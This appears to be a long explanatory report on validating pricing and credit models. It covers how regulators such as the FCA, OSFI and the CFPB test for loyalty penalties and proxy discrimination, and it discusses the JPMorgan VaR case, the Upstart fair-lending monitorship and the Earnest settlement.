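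Compulsory validation for insurers concerns capital. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers, a company can calculate its required capital with its own model if its supervisor approves, and it must then validate that model regularly. Britain kept this duty in its own version of the rules. A capital model estimates how much the insurer could lose in a year so bad that it should occur only once in 200 years. It may take premium income into account, but it does not set premiums. Insurers that use the standard formula instead have no capital model of their own to validate.

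Solvency II gives actuaries some role in pricing. An insurer's actuarial function must give an opinion on underwriting policy, including whether premiums will cover claims and expenses. This requirement is meant to catch premiums that are too low, so a £400 premium for a customer who costs the insurer £300 raises no concern.

| Standard | Firms it covers | Models it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
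| SR 11-7 | US banks | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Replaced in April 2026 |
| SR 26-2 | US banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | Complex quantitative models, except generative and agentic AI | Non-binding |
| SS1/23 | UK banks and some investment firms with approved capital models | All models that inform business decisions | In effect since May 2024 |
| Solvency II and its UK version | Insurers with approved capital models | The capital model | Binding |
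| E-23 | Canadian federally regulated banks and insurers | All models with more than negligible risk, including AI | Takes effect in May 2027 |

The gap exists because different regulators have different jobs. Bank and insurance supervisors of this kind mainly want firms to stay solvent, and a loyalty penalty helps an insurer do that. Regulators such as the FCA are responsible for how firms treat customers, and they can ban the penalty, as the FCA did for British home and motor renewals. But such a ban does not require an insurer to have independent people examine the model that set the price. An insurer can still ask its validators to do this, but it then decides what they examine and whether to act on their findings.

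Canada will go furthest towards closing the gap. OSFI's 2017 guideline applied only to deposit-taking institutions, according to Mondaq's *Model Risk Governance for Financial Institutions*, and the new one adds insurers. The new guideline defines a model broadly enough to include a demand model and an optimiser. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that traditional actuarial models count as models, and lists consumer protection among the things model risk can affect.

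The guideline is less clear about customers. It defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact, including operational and reputational consequences. Harm to customers can raise a model's rating, but an insurer could still argue that a profitable optimiser poses a negligible risk and exempt it from full review. A validator could reply that fines and refunds are financial impacts too, which is much easier to argue successfully after a competitor has paid them.

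### Who can say no?

A validation team that reviews the right model and finds the penalty still has to get someone to change the model. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance encouraged banks to tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, which gives them a reason to report what they find. The British authority goes further on structure. It expects banks with approved capital models to give validators a reporting line separate from that of developers and model owners, and access to the board or its committees when they need to raise a concern.

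It is hard to judge from an organisation chart whether validators have enough standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had led a bank to change a model or how it used one. This is a good test for pricing too. If an insurer's validators have never forced a change to a renewal model, its models may be unusually good, but more likely the validators lack the scope or the power.

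The best-documented example of the problem occurred at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the case. The model measured risk and did not set prices, so the case is evidence about reviewers' authority but not about pricing.

The bank's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. One limit on its trading used value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that the office should exceed on no more than one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office exceeded its $95 million limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The bank then adopted a new VaR model for the portfolio. On 27 January the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and gave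 the traders room to take more risk.

A quantitative analyst in the Chief Investment Office built the model, which relaxed that office's own limit. According to the bank's investigation, he had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he received. JPMorgan's independent Model Review Group examined the model, noticed that staff ran the calculation by copying data by hand between spreadsheets, and warned that this was prone to error. The group still approved the model at the end of January, with a plan for the office to automate the process.

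Time pressure seems to explain much of this. The office was over its limit, and its staff pressed for a quick decision. The bank's investigators found some evidence that the reviewers sped up in response, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws. SR 11-7, which had been in force for nine months, advised withholding or tightly constraining a model with significant deficiencies. JPMorgan imposed a condition but let the office use the model before meeting it.

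The spreadsheets did contain errors. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the analyst had intended to divide by their average. This probably halved the model's volatility estimate. The bank withdrew the model on 10 May, went back to the old one, and revised the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

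A pricing validator could easily face similar pressure. Suppose the review of a renewal optimiser finds that margins rise with tenure, in the month when the insurer needs the new prices to meet its profit target. The obvious compromise is to approve the optimiser on condition that the pricing team reports margins by tenure within six months. That condition has little effect if nobody has the authority to switch the optimiser off when the report fails to arrive. Mounting losses forced JPMorgan to recheck its model, but a loyalty penalty shows up in the accounts as profit, so an insurer may never have a financial reason to look again.

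## Which tests show that prices follow an unstated aim?

A simple comparison of prices can miss a loyalty penalty. Suppose a driver who joined an insurer five years ago costs £250 to insure and pays £330, while a new customer costs £300 and pays £340. The loyal driver pays £10 less, but the insurer makes £80 on that driver and only £40 on the new one.

Comparing raw prices can also make equal treatment look unequal. If the insurer added £40 to every driver's technical price, the loyal driver would pay £290 and the new one £340, and the £50 gap would reflect only risk.

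The British motor insurance market before 2022 looked much like the first case. Chan and colleagues found that average premiums barely varied with how long customers had stayed with their insurer, but margins rose with tenure because long-standing customers cost less to insure and their premiums did not reflect this. Anyone who looked only at premiums would have seen nearly equal treatment.

### Margin against tenure

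The most direct test subtracts the technical price from the final price and checks whether the remainder grows the longer customers stay. A reviewer needs both prices and the tenure of each customer, and fits a line through the data:

margin = α + π × tenure + effects of other characteristics

The slope, π, is the extra margin for each additional year. If the insurer's other customers fell on a straight line between the two drivers, π would be £8 a year.

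The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025), which supports the evaluation by Chan and colleagues, uses a regression of this kind. The FCA measured margin as a share of the price, which is 24% for the loyal driver and 12% for the new one. It sorted policies into about 15,000 groups by underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover, because a firm is likely to price all the policies in a group in the same way. It estimated a separate slope for each group with enough data, controlling for the year, the customer's year of birth and postcode area, and the product. After the ban on price walking, the slopes clustered more closely around zero.

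Regression adjustments can hide a penalty for loyalty. If an insurer keeps long-standing customers on an old product with high margins and sells newcomers a cheaper one, a regression that adjusts for product compares the long-standing customers only with each other. It could show a slope of zero between price and tenure even though long-standing customers pay far more than newcomers.

A positive slope can also appear when no customer's margin has risen. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Q&As on the published rules* include an example in which an insurer adds 20% to the risk price for one group of new customers and 25% for another. If the groups start equal in size, and each year 50% of the first group and 90% of the second renew, the average mark-up is 22.5% among new customers and 24.7% among customers of five years' standing. It rises only because more of the low-margin customers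 have left. A reviewer can distinguish this from price walking by following the same customers from year to year and checking whether their own mark-ups rise.

### When the technical price is wrong

The margin test fails if the technical price is biased. Suppose the insurer's claims model estimates the loyal driver's cost at £290 when it is really £250. The recorded margin is then £40, the same as the new driver's, and the regression shows no difference. An analyst could cause this by accident, by leaving out a characteristic that makes loyal drivers safer, or on purpose, by counting part of the commercial margin as a cost.

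Validators can compare forecast claims with actual claims at each length of customer tenure. They need many policies, because most customers do not claim in a given year, and they need to wait for insurers to settle claims. Chan and colleagues saw average payouts fall in the most recent part of their data, and thought this was probably because many of the claims had not yet been settled.

The measure of cost included expected claims but not the cost of serving each customer. If an insurer adds a £40 margin to everyone's price and another £15 for telephone users to cover the cost of serving them, the measure records a £55 margin for telephone users. Because these customers are more likely to be elderly, a service cost could look like a penalty on older people.

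During the period, several firms also changed how they calculated expected claims. Average expected claims for home policies rose by 49%, from £92.26 to £137.51, while the average premium for the core policy rose by 5%. Based on these averages, the margin fell from 58% of the premium to 40%. More expensive repairs, new calculation methods and a real fall in margins could each explain part of these changes, but the averages don't show how much each contributed.

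### Pairs of quotes

A reviewer with access to the pricing system can mostly avoid relying on the technical price by copying a batch of real customer records, changing only the tenure, and comparing the resulting prices with the originals, as a validator might in a sensitivity analysis. If the system uses tenure to predict claims, the reviewer also needs to subtract the difference between the two technical prices from the difference between the prices charged.

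The copied customer records have to be realistic. If a rule limits how far a premium can fall from last year's, a copy changed to show ten years' tenure also needs the previous premium that such a customer would have had. Keeping the original customer's previous premium would hide the effect of the rule. The reviewer should check individual price differences as well as the average, in which £30 increases for half the customers would cancel out £30 reductions for the rest.

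The blind spot is still a penalty that works through other inputs, such as automatic renewal.

### The equivalent new business price

*ICOBS 6B Home insurance and motor insurance pricing*, part of the rulebook of Britain's FCA, caps a customer's renewal price at what the same person would pay as a newcomer. This makes the paired comparison a legal test. If the insurer in the example adds £40 to the technical price for all new customers, the loyal driver would pay £290 as a newcomer, so the £330 renewal price is £40 over the ceiling, even though it is £10 less than the actual new customer pays.

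The calculation needs no separate estimate of the margin. It also detects some proxies that paired quotes miss. For example, if an insurer adds £40 to the renewal price of customers with automatic renewal, it will breach the ceiling unless it also adds £40 to the price it would quote them as new customers.

Much of the rule defines this hypothetical new customer. The insurer must assume that the customer arrives through the channel they originally used, and each price comparison website counts as a separate channel. Cashback, shopping vouchers and free months of cover offered to new customers lower the price ceiling, but a free toy does not. If the insurer no longer sells the product to new customers, it must use the price of the most similar product it still sells, adjusted for differences in cost.

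Insurers still have some discretion over renewal prices. An insurer may base new customers' prices partly on behaviour, such as how long before the start date they asked for a quote. Renewing customers don't ask for a quote, so the FCA lets firms decide what to assume for them. An insurer that charges last-minute buyers more could treat everyone who renews as a last-minute buyer, although it would then struggle to satisfy a separate ban on systematic discrimination by tenure.

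The FCA could not make the exact comparison because its data included what each customer paid but not what the same person would have paid as a new customer. It regressed margin on tenure instead. The insurer can make the exact comparison for every renewal.

### From a duty of fairness to a specification

British insurers already had a general duty to act in their customers' best interests, but a pricing director and a regulator could argue at length about whether an extra £40 of margin breached it. Checking whether one price is higher than another, such as £330 against £290, leaves much less room for dispute.

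The rule applies the same idea to whole systems. A pricing model should not set systematically higher prices the longer customers stay, and the FCA does not expect the gap between an individual's risk price and final price to grow with tenure. Firms must keep records of their assessments, their controls on pricing models and "any appropriate independent oversight". The rule gives validators a specific property to test, though its wording does not require a full independent validation.

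The FCA's *General insurance pricing attestation multi-firm review* (2022) examined the records behind 66 firms' first formal declarations of compliance. Together, these firms held over 70% of the market. Only 11 supplied records that met the regulator's expectations. Another 27 described their controls but gave no evidence that they worked, and the other 28 gave too little detail. Some managers had relied mainly on an internal audit report.

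The FCA then met 15 of the firms and was mostly satisfied that the missing evidence existed. Managers had generally seen test results while their firms were preparing for the rule, but the file they used when they signed didn't include them. The review is therefore better evidence of poor record-keeping than of overcharging. The FCA concluded that most firms had taken appropriate action.

An insurer can meet the specification and still charge loyal customers more. The FCA confirms that firms may set lower margins for new customers whom they expect to leave soon. An insurer could charge £400 from the first day to someone it expects to stay, and £340 to a likely switcher who costs the same to insure. Neither customer's renewal price would exceed the new business price, and neither margin would grow. Competition limits this because many people buying a first policy compare quotes, but it does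 less to protect someone who picks a familiar brand without comparing.

Chan and colleagues describe two ways of using several products to similar effect. In brand cycling, a firm launches a brand at a low price, gains customers and then raises the price for everyone. New customers stop coming but existing ones stay, and the firm attracts newcomers through another brand. In tiered pricing, a firm renames its existing product "Gold" and sells a cheaper "Bronze" version to newcomers. Every customer may pay exactly the new business price for the product they hold.

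Such products can also serve people who want cheaper cover. The comparison site Go.Compare reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since January 2022, a period when household budgets were also under pressure. The rule forbids moving existing customers to a superficially different product mainly to charge them more. In other cases, supervisors have to examine each firm's reasons, which brings back some of the disputes that the numerical ceiling was meant to avoid.

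### Switching off the demand model

Someone with access to the optimiser can measure how much of each price comes from predictions about which customers will stay. They give every customer the same demand curve, keep the goal, technical prices and business rules unchanged, and run the optimiser again. The difference between the old and new prices is the demand model's contribution.

In the earlier motor example, a switcher and a loyal customer each cost £300 to insure and paid £340 and £400 respectively. If both are given the same demand curve, with an attachment, a, halfway between their own values, the optimiser charges each of them about £367. The demand model had therefore added £33 to the loyal customer's price and taken £27 off the switcher's. A different shared curve would change the £367, but the two prices would still be equal because the optimiser would have the same inputs for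 both customers.

Rerunning the system without anything the demand model has inferred about a customer is probably the strongest test when a demand model feeds an optimiser. It works even when tenure is not an input, because it removes those inferences whichever inputs they came from.

The result is harder to interpret when customers' costs differ. On the same shared curve, a customer who costs £250 would get a price of about £355, a margin of £105, compared with £67 for the customer who costs £300. A profit-maximising seller passes on only part of a cost saving, so the safer driver pays a higher margin even though the optimiser no longer has information about loyalty. In a real market, competitors would also quote the safer driver less. The reviewer should therefore assume that all customers respond in the same way to price relative to the market, rather than to price in pounds.

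A rerun cannot detect a penalty outside the demand model. For example, a rule that adds 3% at every renewal would raise both the old and the new price, so its effect would largely cancel out when the two are compared. The effect of an inflated technical price would largely cancel out in the same way.

### Fitting a simple model to the final prices

A reviewer who cannot run the system but has its outputs can fit a surrogate, a simple model such as a regression or a small decision tree that predicts the final price from customers' characteristics. The surrogate approximates the whole system, including the business rules. If price depends only on risk, as documented, the technical price alone should predict the final price closely. If adding automatic renewal or tenure improves the predictions a lot, the documentation is probably incomplete.

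A surrogate's results depend on which characteristics the reviewer includes. Take the earlier optimiser that used other inputs to identify loyal customers and was right nine times in ten. If the loyal customers are also the long-standing ones, a surrogate that uses only tenure shows them paying £48 more on average. A surrogate that also includes the optimiser's classification attributes the full £60 difference between the optimiser's two prices to that classification and nothing to tenure. Both are accurate, since the first shows who pays more and the second shows how the system decides. But a reviewer who fitted only the second surrogate and looked at its figure for tenure would wrongly clear the system.

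Simple models can also miss a penalty that affects a small group, such as people over 70 who have stayed for more than ten years. The reviewer should check how much of the variation in price the surrogate fails to explain, and whether its errors grow with tenure. Even a close fit shows only that the system behaves as if it charged for loyalty, not that anybody wrote a loyalty charge into the code.

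### Monitoring after launch

A system that passes every test at launch can fail later, because firms retrain models, change products and make mistakes. To monitor for this, firms repeat the margin test on live prices for each tenure band, product and channel. Monitoring works best if the firm decides in advance how large a gap will trigger an investigation, since otherwise a pricing team can explain away each small increase in the gap.

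In Britain, firms send the FCA pricing data broken down by tenure, and many of the supervisors' investigations began with this data. Chan and colleagues describe one of the technical errors that supervisors found, a fault that stopped a change in a customer's details from reaching the price calculation. A few firms had misunderstood the rules, and supervisors found no evidence of deliberate avoidance. Firms that could explain their rising margins often pointed to the mix of customers, as in the example with mark-ups of 20% and 25%.

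Errors plausibly caused most of the breaches. An error that raises a renewal price is a breach, while the same error in the customer's favour is not, so a firm with purely random faults will still break the rule. The explanation about customer mix is less reassuring, because it would also fit a firm that deliberately charged more from the start to people it expected to stay. The rule permits that, so supervisors had little reason to pursue it.

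The FCA has since cut back its reporting requirements. Its *Data Decommissioning (No 2) Instrument 2025* (2025) abolished the senior manager's annual declaration of compliance from August 2025. According to Insurance Age's *FCA looks at removing further unnecessary data reporting*, the regulator thought there were "more proportionate ways" to hold managers accountable. From April 2026, the FCA's *Data Decommissioning Instrument 2026* (2026) removed three subsidiary pricing returns and kept the main one. In *Regulatory Priorities* (2026), its plan for insurance supervision, the FCA promises to consult on simplifying the pricing data further.

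Two of the three deleted returns gave separate figures for closed books, meaning products that attract few or no new customers. The main test is weakest for these products because their equivalent new business price is the hardest to establish, and monitoring is losing detail on them.

### The 2025 evaluation

Chan and colleagues had far more detailed data than the annual returns provide. In spring 2024 the FCA collected records for about one in ten customers of 16 home insurers, which had about 80% of the home market, and 13 motor insurers, which had about 57% of the motor market. The records ran from 2019 to March 2024 and covered 7.8 million home policies and 11.7 million motor policies, counting each renewal separately.

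| Market and period | New customers paid | Existing customers paid | Existing minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 2019–2021 | £176.64 | £272.02 | +£95.38 |
| Home, 2022–March 2024 | £222.36 | £271.53 | +£49.17 |
| Motor, 2019–2021 | £458.24 | £437.48 | −£20.76 |
| Motor, 2022–March 2024 | £569.38 | £460.19 | −£109.19 |

The price gap between new and existing home customers almost halved because new customers paid more. Existing customers paid only 49p less, although inflation made that a larger cut in real terms.

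The regulator counts the wider gap in motor insurance as a success, and general inflation explains little of the change. If every motor premium had risen by the overall average of about 12%, the gap would have grown only to about £23. But the gap could also have widened because the mix of new customers became riskier or because repair costs rose most for risky drivers. The margins are better evidence. In both markets, they still rose with tenure after the ban, but much less steeply.

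Chan and colleagues also asked whether the ban had lowered the average price. Every firm had to comply, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. They relied instead on differences in how much firms had walked prices before the ban. The FCA took the slope π for each group of policies in 2021 and fitted this equation:

price = group effect + month effect + β × (π × after)

Here "after" is 1 for policies that started in or after January 2022 and 0 for earlier ones. The group effect accounts for lasting differences between groups, and the month effect accounts for events that affected every group equally, such as general inflation. The coefficient β then shows whether prices fell further in the groups that had walked prices most.

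For motor insurance, β was −247. This means that if one group's margin had risen by 10 percentage points more per year of tenure than another's, its average price fell by about £25 relative to the other's after the ban. The FCA multiplied β by the fall in the average slope, about 0.027 based on the published figures, to estimate a saving of £6.63 per policy (95% confidence interval £0.68 to £12.59). The central estimate comes to about £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the FCA's forecast of £2.5 billion.

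The estimate is fragile. The annex includes several other versions of the motor regression:

| Version | β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, with extreme prices removed | −247 | 113 |
| Simpler measure of price walking | −233 | 124 |
| Only the most extreme prices removed | −210 | 163 |
| All prices kept | −167 | 197 |
| Adjusted for tenure, age, area, vehicle and automatic renewal | −157 | 159 |

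All five estimates are negative, but only the main one is statistically significant. The FCA preferred it because some recorded prices were unrealistic, and because groups with steep and flat slopes had followed similar price trends before the ban, which made further adjustments less necessary. Even so, the standard errors are too small because they leave out the uncertainty in each group's estimated slope.

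The comparison between groups also has problems. Price comparison websites sold 42% of the policies in the groups with above-median slopes but 5% in the others, so changes specific to those websites could be mistaken for effects of the ban. Firms that had not walked prices may have raised theirs once their rivals' introductory offers disappeared, which would exaggerate the apparent saving at firms that had. Many firms changed their pricing before January 2022, which would make the measured effect too small.

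New motor customers' prices fell in the high-slope groups relative to the others, and by more than renewal prices did (β was −614 for new customers and −320 for renewals). This is harder to explain, because the ban should have raised new customers' prices most in the groups that had offered the deepest introductory discounts. Chan and colleagues left this breakdown by customer type out of the main evaluation because such results are difficult to interpret. The breakdown suggests that the regression reflects something besides the end of price walking, so £6.63 is better treated as a rough indication than as a measurement.

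They suggest that home premiums showed no significant effect because the effect may have been too small to detect, or because competition may have been weaker than in motor insurance. The ten largest insurers had about 80% of the home market, compared with 65% of the motor market. The loyalty penalty may still have disappeared despite this result, because insurers could remove it without changing the average price by charging new customers more and existing customers correspondingly less.

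## How are stand-ins for protected characteristics found in lending and insurance models?

An insurer testing for a loyalty penalty can look up how long each customer has stayed. But American lenders usually have no record of applicants' race, except in mortgage lending, to use in testing whether a model treats Black and white applicants differently. Lenders also leave race out of their models to comply with the law, but the other inputs can still carry information about race, as they can about tenure.

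Actuaries call the use of such stand-ins proxy discrimination. It can happen without anyone intending it, because a model trained only to predict claims or defaults accurately will use whatever information its inputs contain about a protected characteristic if that characteristic helps with the prediction.

### Pricing without knowing a customer's sex

European Union law bars insurers from charging men and women different premiums. Suppose a motor insurer there sells only to builders and nurses, in equal numbers. Nine in ten builders are men and nine in ten nurses are women. Builders cost €100 more to insure than nurses of the same sex, and men cost €200 more than women in the same job. The insurer deletes sex from its data and prices on occupation alone.

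Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, give formulas for what happens next. Let x be the inputs the insurer may use, d the protected characteristic, and m(x, d) the expected claims of a customer with both. An insurer that ignores d ends up charging what they call the unawareness price:

unawareness price = sum over d of m(x, d) × P(d | x)

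Here P(d | x) is the probability that a customer with inputs x belongs to group d. The insurer never calculates this probability, but a model fitted to occupation alone still produces this average because most of the builders' claims in the insurer's records came from men.

Their discrimination-free price replaces that probability with one that does not depend on x:

discrimination-free price = sum over d of m(x, d) × P*(d)

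The natural choice for P*(d) is the group's share of all customers, which in the example is 50% for each sex.

| Customer | Share of customers | Expected claims | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male builder | 45% | €600 | €580 | €500 |
| Female builder | 5% | €400 | €580 | €500 |
| Male nurse | 5% | €500 | €320 | €400 |
| Female nurse | 45% | €300 | €320 | €400 |

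When the insurer removes sex from the model, builders pay €260 more than nurses. Of that, €100 reflects the job. The other €160 is the €200 cost difference between men and women multiplied by the 80-percentage-point difference in the share of men between the two jobs. If either difference were zero, there would be no proxy discrimination. An input that predicts sex almost perfectly therefore causes no proxy discrimination if sex makes no difference to claims once the insurer knows the other inputs.

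A reviewer can use the second formula to test prices without using it to set them. The reviewer fits a claims model that includes the protected characteristic, averages the model's predictions over that characteristic, and compares the result with what the insurer charges. By this test, builders in the example pay €80 too much and nurses €80 too little.

### Objections to the discrimination-free price

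The most practical objection is that the insurer must collect information it may not use, customers' sex, to estimate m(x, d). Customers may refuse to give their race or religion, and the law may forbid asking. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses the case in which insurers get this information only in a privacy-protected form. The estimates also depend on unusual customers. The insurer has few female builders in its records and so has little evidence for the €400, yet that figure now has half the weight in every builder's price.

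Under the new price, men in the example still pay more than women on average (€490 against €410), because more men are builders. The gap is €80, down from €208 under the unawareness price. This will satisfy somebody who thinks people should pay for the risks of their jobs, but not somebody who thinks men and women should pay the same on average.

Total premiums may also fail to cover claims. If male builders cost €700 rather than €600, average claims would be €495, but the discrimination-free price would bring in an average of only €475. Lindholm and colleagues allow other choices of P*(d) that restore the balance, and here the insurer could give men a weight of 58%. Competition is harder to deal with, because an insurer can hardly make this change alone. With the original €600 cost, a rival that still charged the unawareness price would offer nurses €320 and win them, leaving the first insurer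 with builders who pay €500 and cost €580.

Lindholm and colleagues say that arguments from causal statistics can justify replacing P(d | x), but only if claims follow a certain causal pattern. The formula also corrects only the technical price. If women were less likely to shop around than men in the same job, a demand model that doesn't use sex as an input could still lead to a higher margin for nurses, because most nurses are women. The insurer would have to average sex out of the demand model as well.

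### Testing a lender's model for proxies

The fullest public account of such testing at a lender is about Upstart, an American platform whose machine-learning models approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that such loans cost otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would test the model as an independent monitor.

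Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of its four reports, defines the two kinds of discrimination it tested for. Disparate treatment is intentional and includes putting race or a close proxy for it into a credit model. A close proxy usually means a variable that is useful solely or largely because it correlates with the protected characteristic. Disparate impact requires no intent, and is unlawful if a model disproportionately harms a protected group and either serves no legitimate business need or serves one that a less discriminatory alternative could also meet.

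Both tests require some information about which group each applicant belongs to. In its second report, from November 2021, Relman Colfax describes estimating race from a person's surname and address. Someone with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half a person in each group. This avoids assigning each person to a single group, but it can understate a real gap. If two people both have 50% probabilities, and the lender rejects the one who is Black and approves the one who is white, the method records no difference between the groups. The method was also too unreliable for the monitor to test outcomes for Native American or multiracial applicants.

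To look for proxies, the monitor, Relman Colfax, tried to predict borrowers' race from Upstart's inputs. It scored each attempt from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both false identifications and missed ones. Guessing from the racial mix of borrowers alone scored 0.434, a simple regression using all the inputs scored 0.495, and a more flexible model scored 0.480. Relman Colfax concluded that the inputs were not strong predictors of race. The evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, partly because errors in the estimated race labels would also lower the scores.

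If a variable had predicted race, the monitor would have run a second test, retraining the lender's model on white applicants only, and then on non-white applicants only, with and without the variable. If the variable improved predictions in neither group, its usefulness in the full model probably came from telling the groups apart. As in the insurance example, a proxy does harm only if the characteristic it reveals also affects the prediction. In the case of age, some of Upstart's inputs were good at identifying applicants aged 62 or over, but the monitor found no evidence that this was the main reason they predicted repayment. Upstart still agreed to make some of those inputs less detailed.

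The machine-learning model combines inputs in ways nobody specified, and the method can't show what those combinations are. An applicant's college and payment history might each reveal little about race but a lot together. For this reason, Relman Colfax would not rule out proxies altogether.

### Measuring the gap

For approvals, the monitor divided one group's approval rate by another's, and a ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives. A lender that approves 54% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants has a ratio of exactly 0.90. For interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely rates vary among all applicants, and set the threshold at 0.30.

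The margin tests for loyalty subtract each customer's cost before comparing prices. Relman Colfax chose not to adjust for creditworthiness at this stage, because even a legitimate measure of credit risk might have a less discriminatory substitute. A gap in its unadjusted figures therefore warrants investigation but does not prove discrimination.

Upstart's approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat higher interest rates, but none of these gaps reached the threshold of 0.30 standard deviations. That threshold is lenient. If rates have a standard deviation of seven percentage points, one group could pay 22% on average and another 20%, and the gap would be 0.29 standard deviations. On a $10,000 loan, a borrower paying the higher rate would owe about $200 more interest in the first year.

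### Searching for a less discriminatory model

According to *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a lender using traditional statistical models could look for a less discriminatory version only by adding or dropping variables, such as replacing one credit score with another. Machine learning gives it many more options. The monitor tried large numbers of variable combinations and also changed the settings that control how the model learns. Upstart later adopted adversarial debiasing, in which a second model checks the first for disparities and provides feedback to reduce them.

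*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such searches should nearly always succeed, because many different models can perform a task about equally well. Relman Colfax was less optimistic. In its experience, the alternatives often score worse because the lender has tuned its existing model to the measure used to compare them.

The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), singles out two alternative models. Both raised the approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and under Model 4 the ratio was at least 0.90 for every group tested.

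| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Inside the monitor's range of 10 points | Yes | No |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The last two rows assume that Upstart's existing model predicts borrowers' behaviour perfectly, which it does not. Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so both alternatives would have increased its direct revenue at its partners' expense. Model 2 identified likely defaulters as well as the existing model did, so most of its extra error presumably came from predicting who would repay early.

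Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its own model before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

Suppose the existing model has an error score of 100, give or take 10, and an alternative scores 105. The monitor would accept the alternative because 105 is within the existing model's range of 90 to 110. Upstart would compare the two models directly. Both are applied to the same borrowers, so a bad year raises both scores, and the difference between them might be 5, give or take 1, which would make the alternative clearly worse.

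Upstart has the better statistical argument, since comparing two models on the same borrowers shows more precisely which predicts better. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, the monitor trained a standard model and a less discriminatory one on older loans. The less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points worse on held-out loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This supports the monitor's position only weakly, because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose which variables to drop.

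The monitor's range is also flawed, because a lender that is less certain about its model gets a wider range and would have to sacrifice more accuracy. A better standard might be the fall in performance that the lender already accepts elsewhere. Some lenders let a performance measure fall by 5% before they rebuild a model, and would find it hard to argue that the same fall is intolerable when the alternative model helps Black applicants. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists other rules of thumb in use, such as allowing a loss of no more than one or two percentage points, or checking that the alternative still beats an earlier version of the lender's system.

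By the final report, Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, but not this one. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that lenders who require an alternative model to perform exactly as well as the original may rarely, if ever, adopt one, however elaborate their testing. Upstart had reported that none of its internal tests identified unlawful discrimination, and the monitor did not find that it had broken the law. But an advocacy group raised the concern about education data, and it took the outside monitor to publicly measure the approval gap and produce a model that would have narrowed it.

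### What government investigators found

Upstart volunteered for scrutiny, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, examined other lenders. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reports that Black and Hispanic applicants at credit card lenders had disproportionately poor outcomes in both approvals and pricing, and that some of the lenders' scoring models contributed.

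The examiners then used free, publicly available debiasing software to build alternative models, keeping each lender's credit strategy and type of machine-learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared able to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. The lenders had not searched adequately for such alternatives. Because anyone could use the software, a lack of effort or incentive is a more likely explanation than technical difficulty.

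Some models at car finance companies had more than 1,000 inputs, and the companies had no process for adequately reviewing them for discrimination risk before using them. The companies' own analysis identified the inputs that best predicted protected characteristics, but they did not have to act on the results. They kept some of these inputs if they seemed to improve accuracy at all, without checking by how much or documenting a business reason.

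The CFPB named no lenders and published no figures for the disparities or the loss of accuracy, so outsiders can't check its judgement that the alternatives were comparable. Lenders might reasonably dispute it, as Upstart did.

The student lender Earnest agreed on 10 July 2025 to pay $2.5 million and change its practices after a state investigation, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denies the allegations, and no court tested them.

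The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, focuses on one input to Earnest's refinancing model, the cohort default rate, which is the average rate at which borrowers from a given college default on their loans. Two applicants with identical incomes and debts could get different scores because borrowers from their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The office alleges that the input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be disadvantaged in approvals and loan terms. Earnest removed the input in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement.

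People had chosen the variables and weights in that model by hand, so finding the college default rate in it required no sophisticated method. According to the office, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Its written policy required the compliance officer to receive a certificate that each new lending criterion met the fair-lending policy, but the officer never received one. The office also alleges that Earnest designed a later model, at least in part, to replicate decisions from the earlier refinancing business. Anyone reviewing such a model would also need to examine the old decisions, because reproducing them accurately would not justify the model if they were unfair.

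Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. Like an insurer's cupping rule, this rule could easily have been outside the scope of a model validation.

### Mortgage rates with the credit risk taken out

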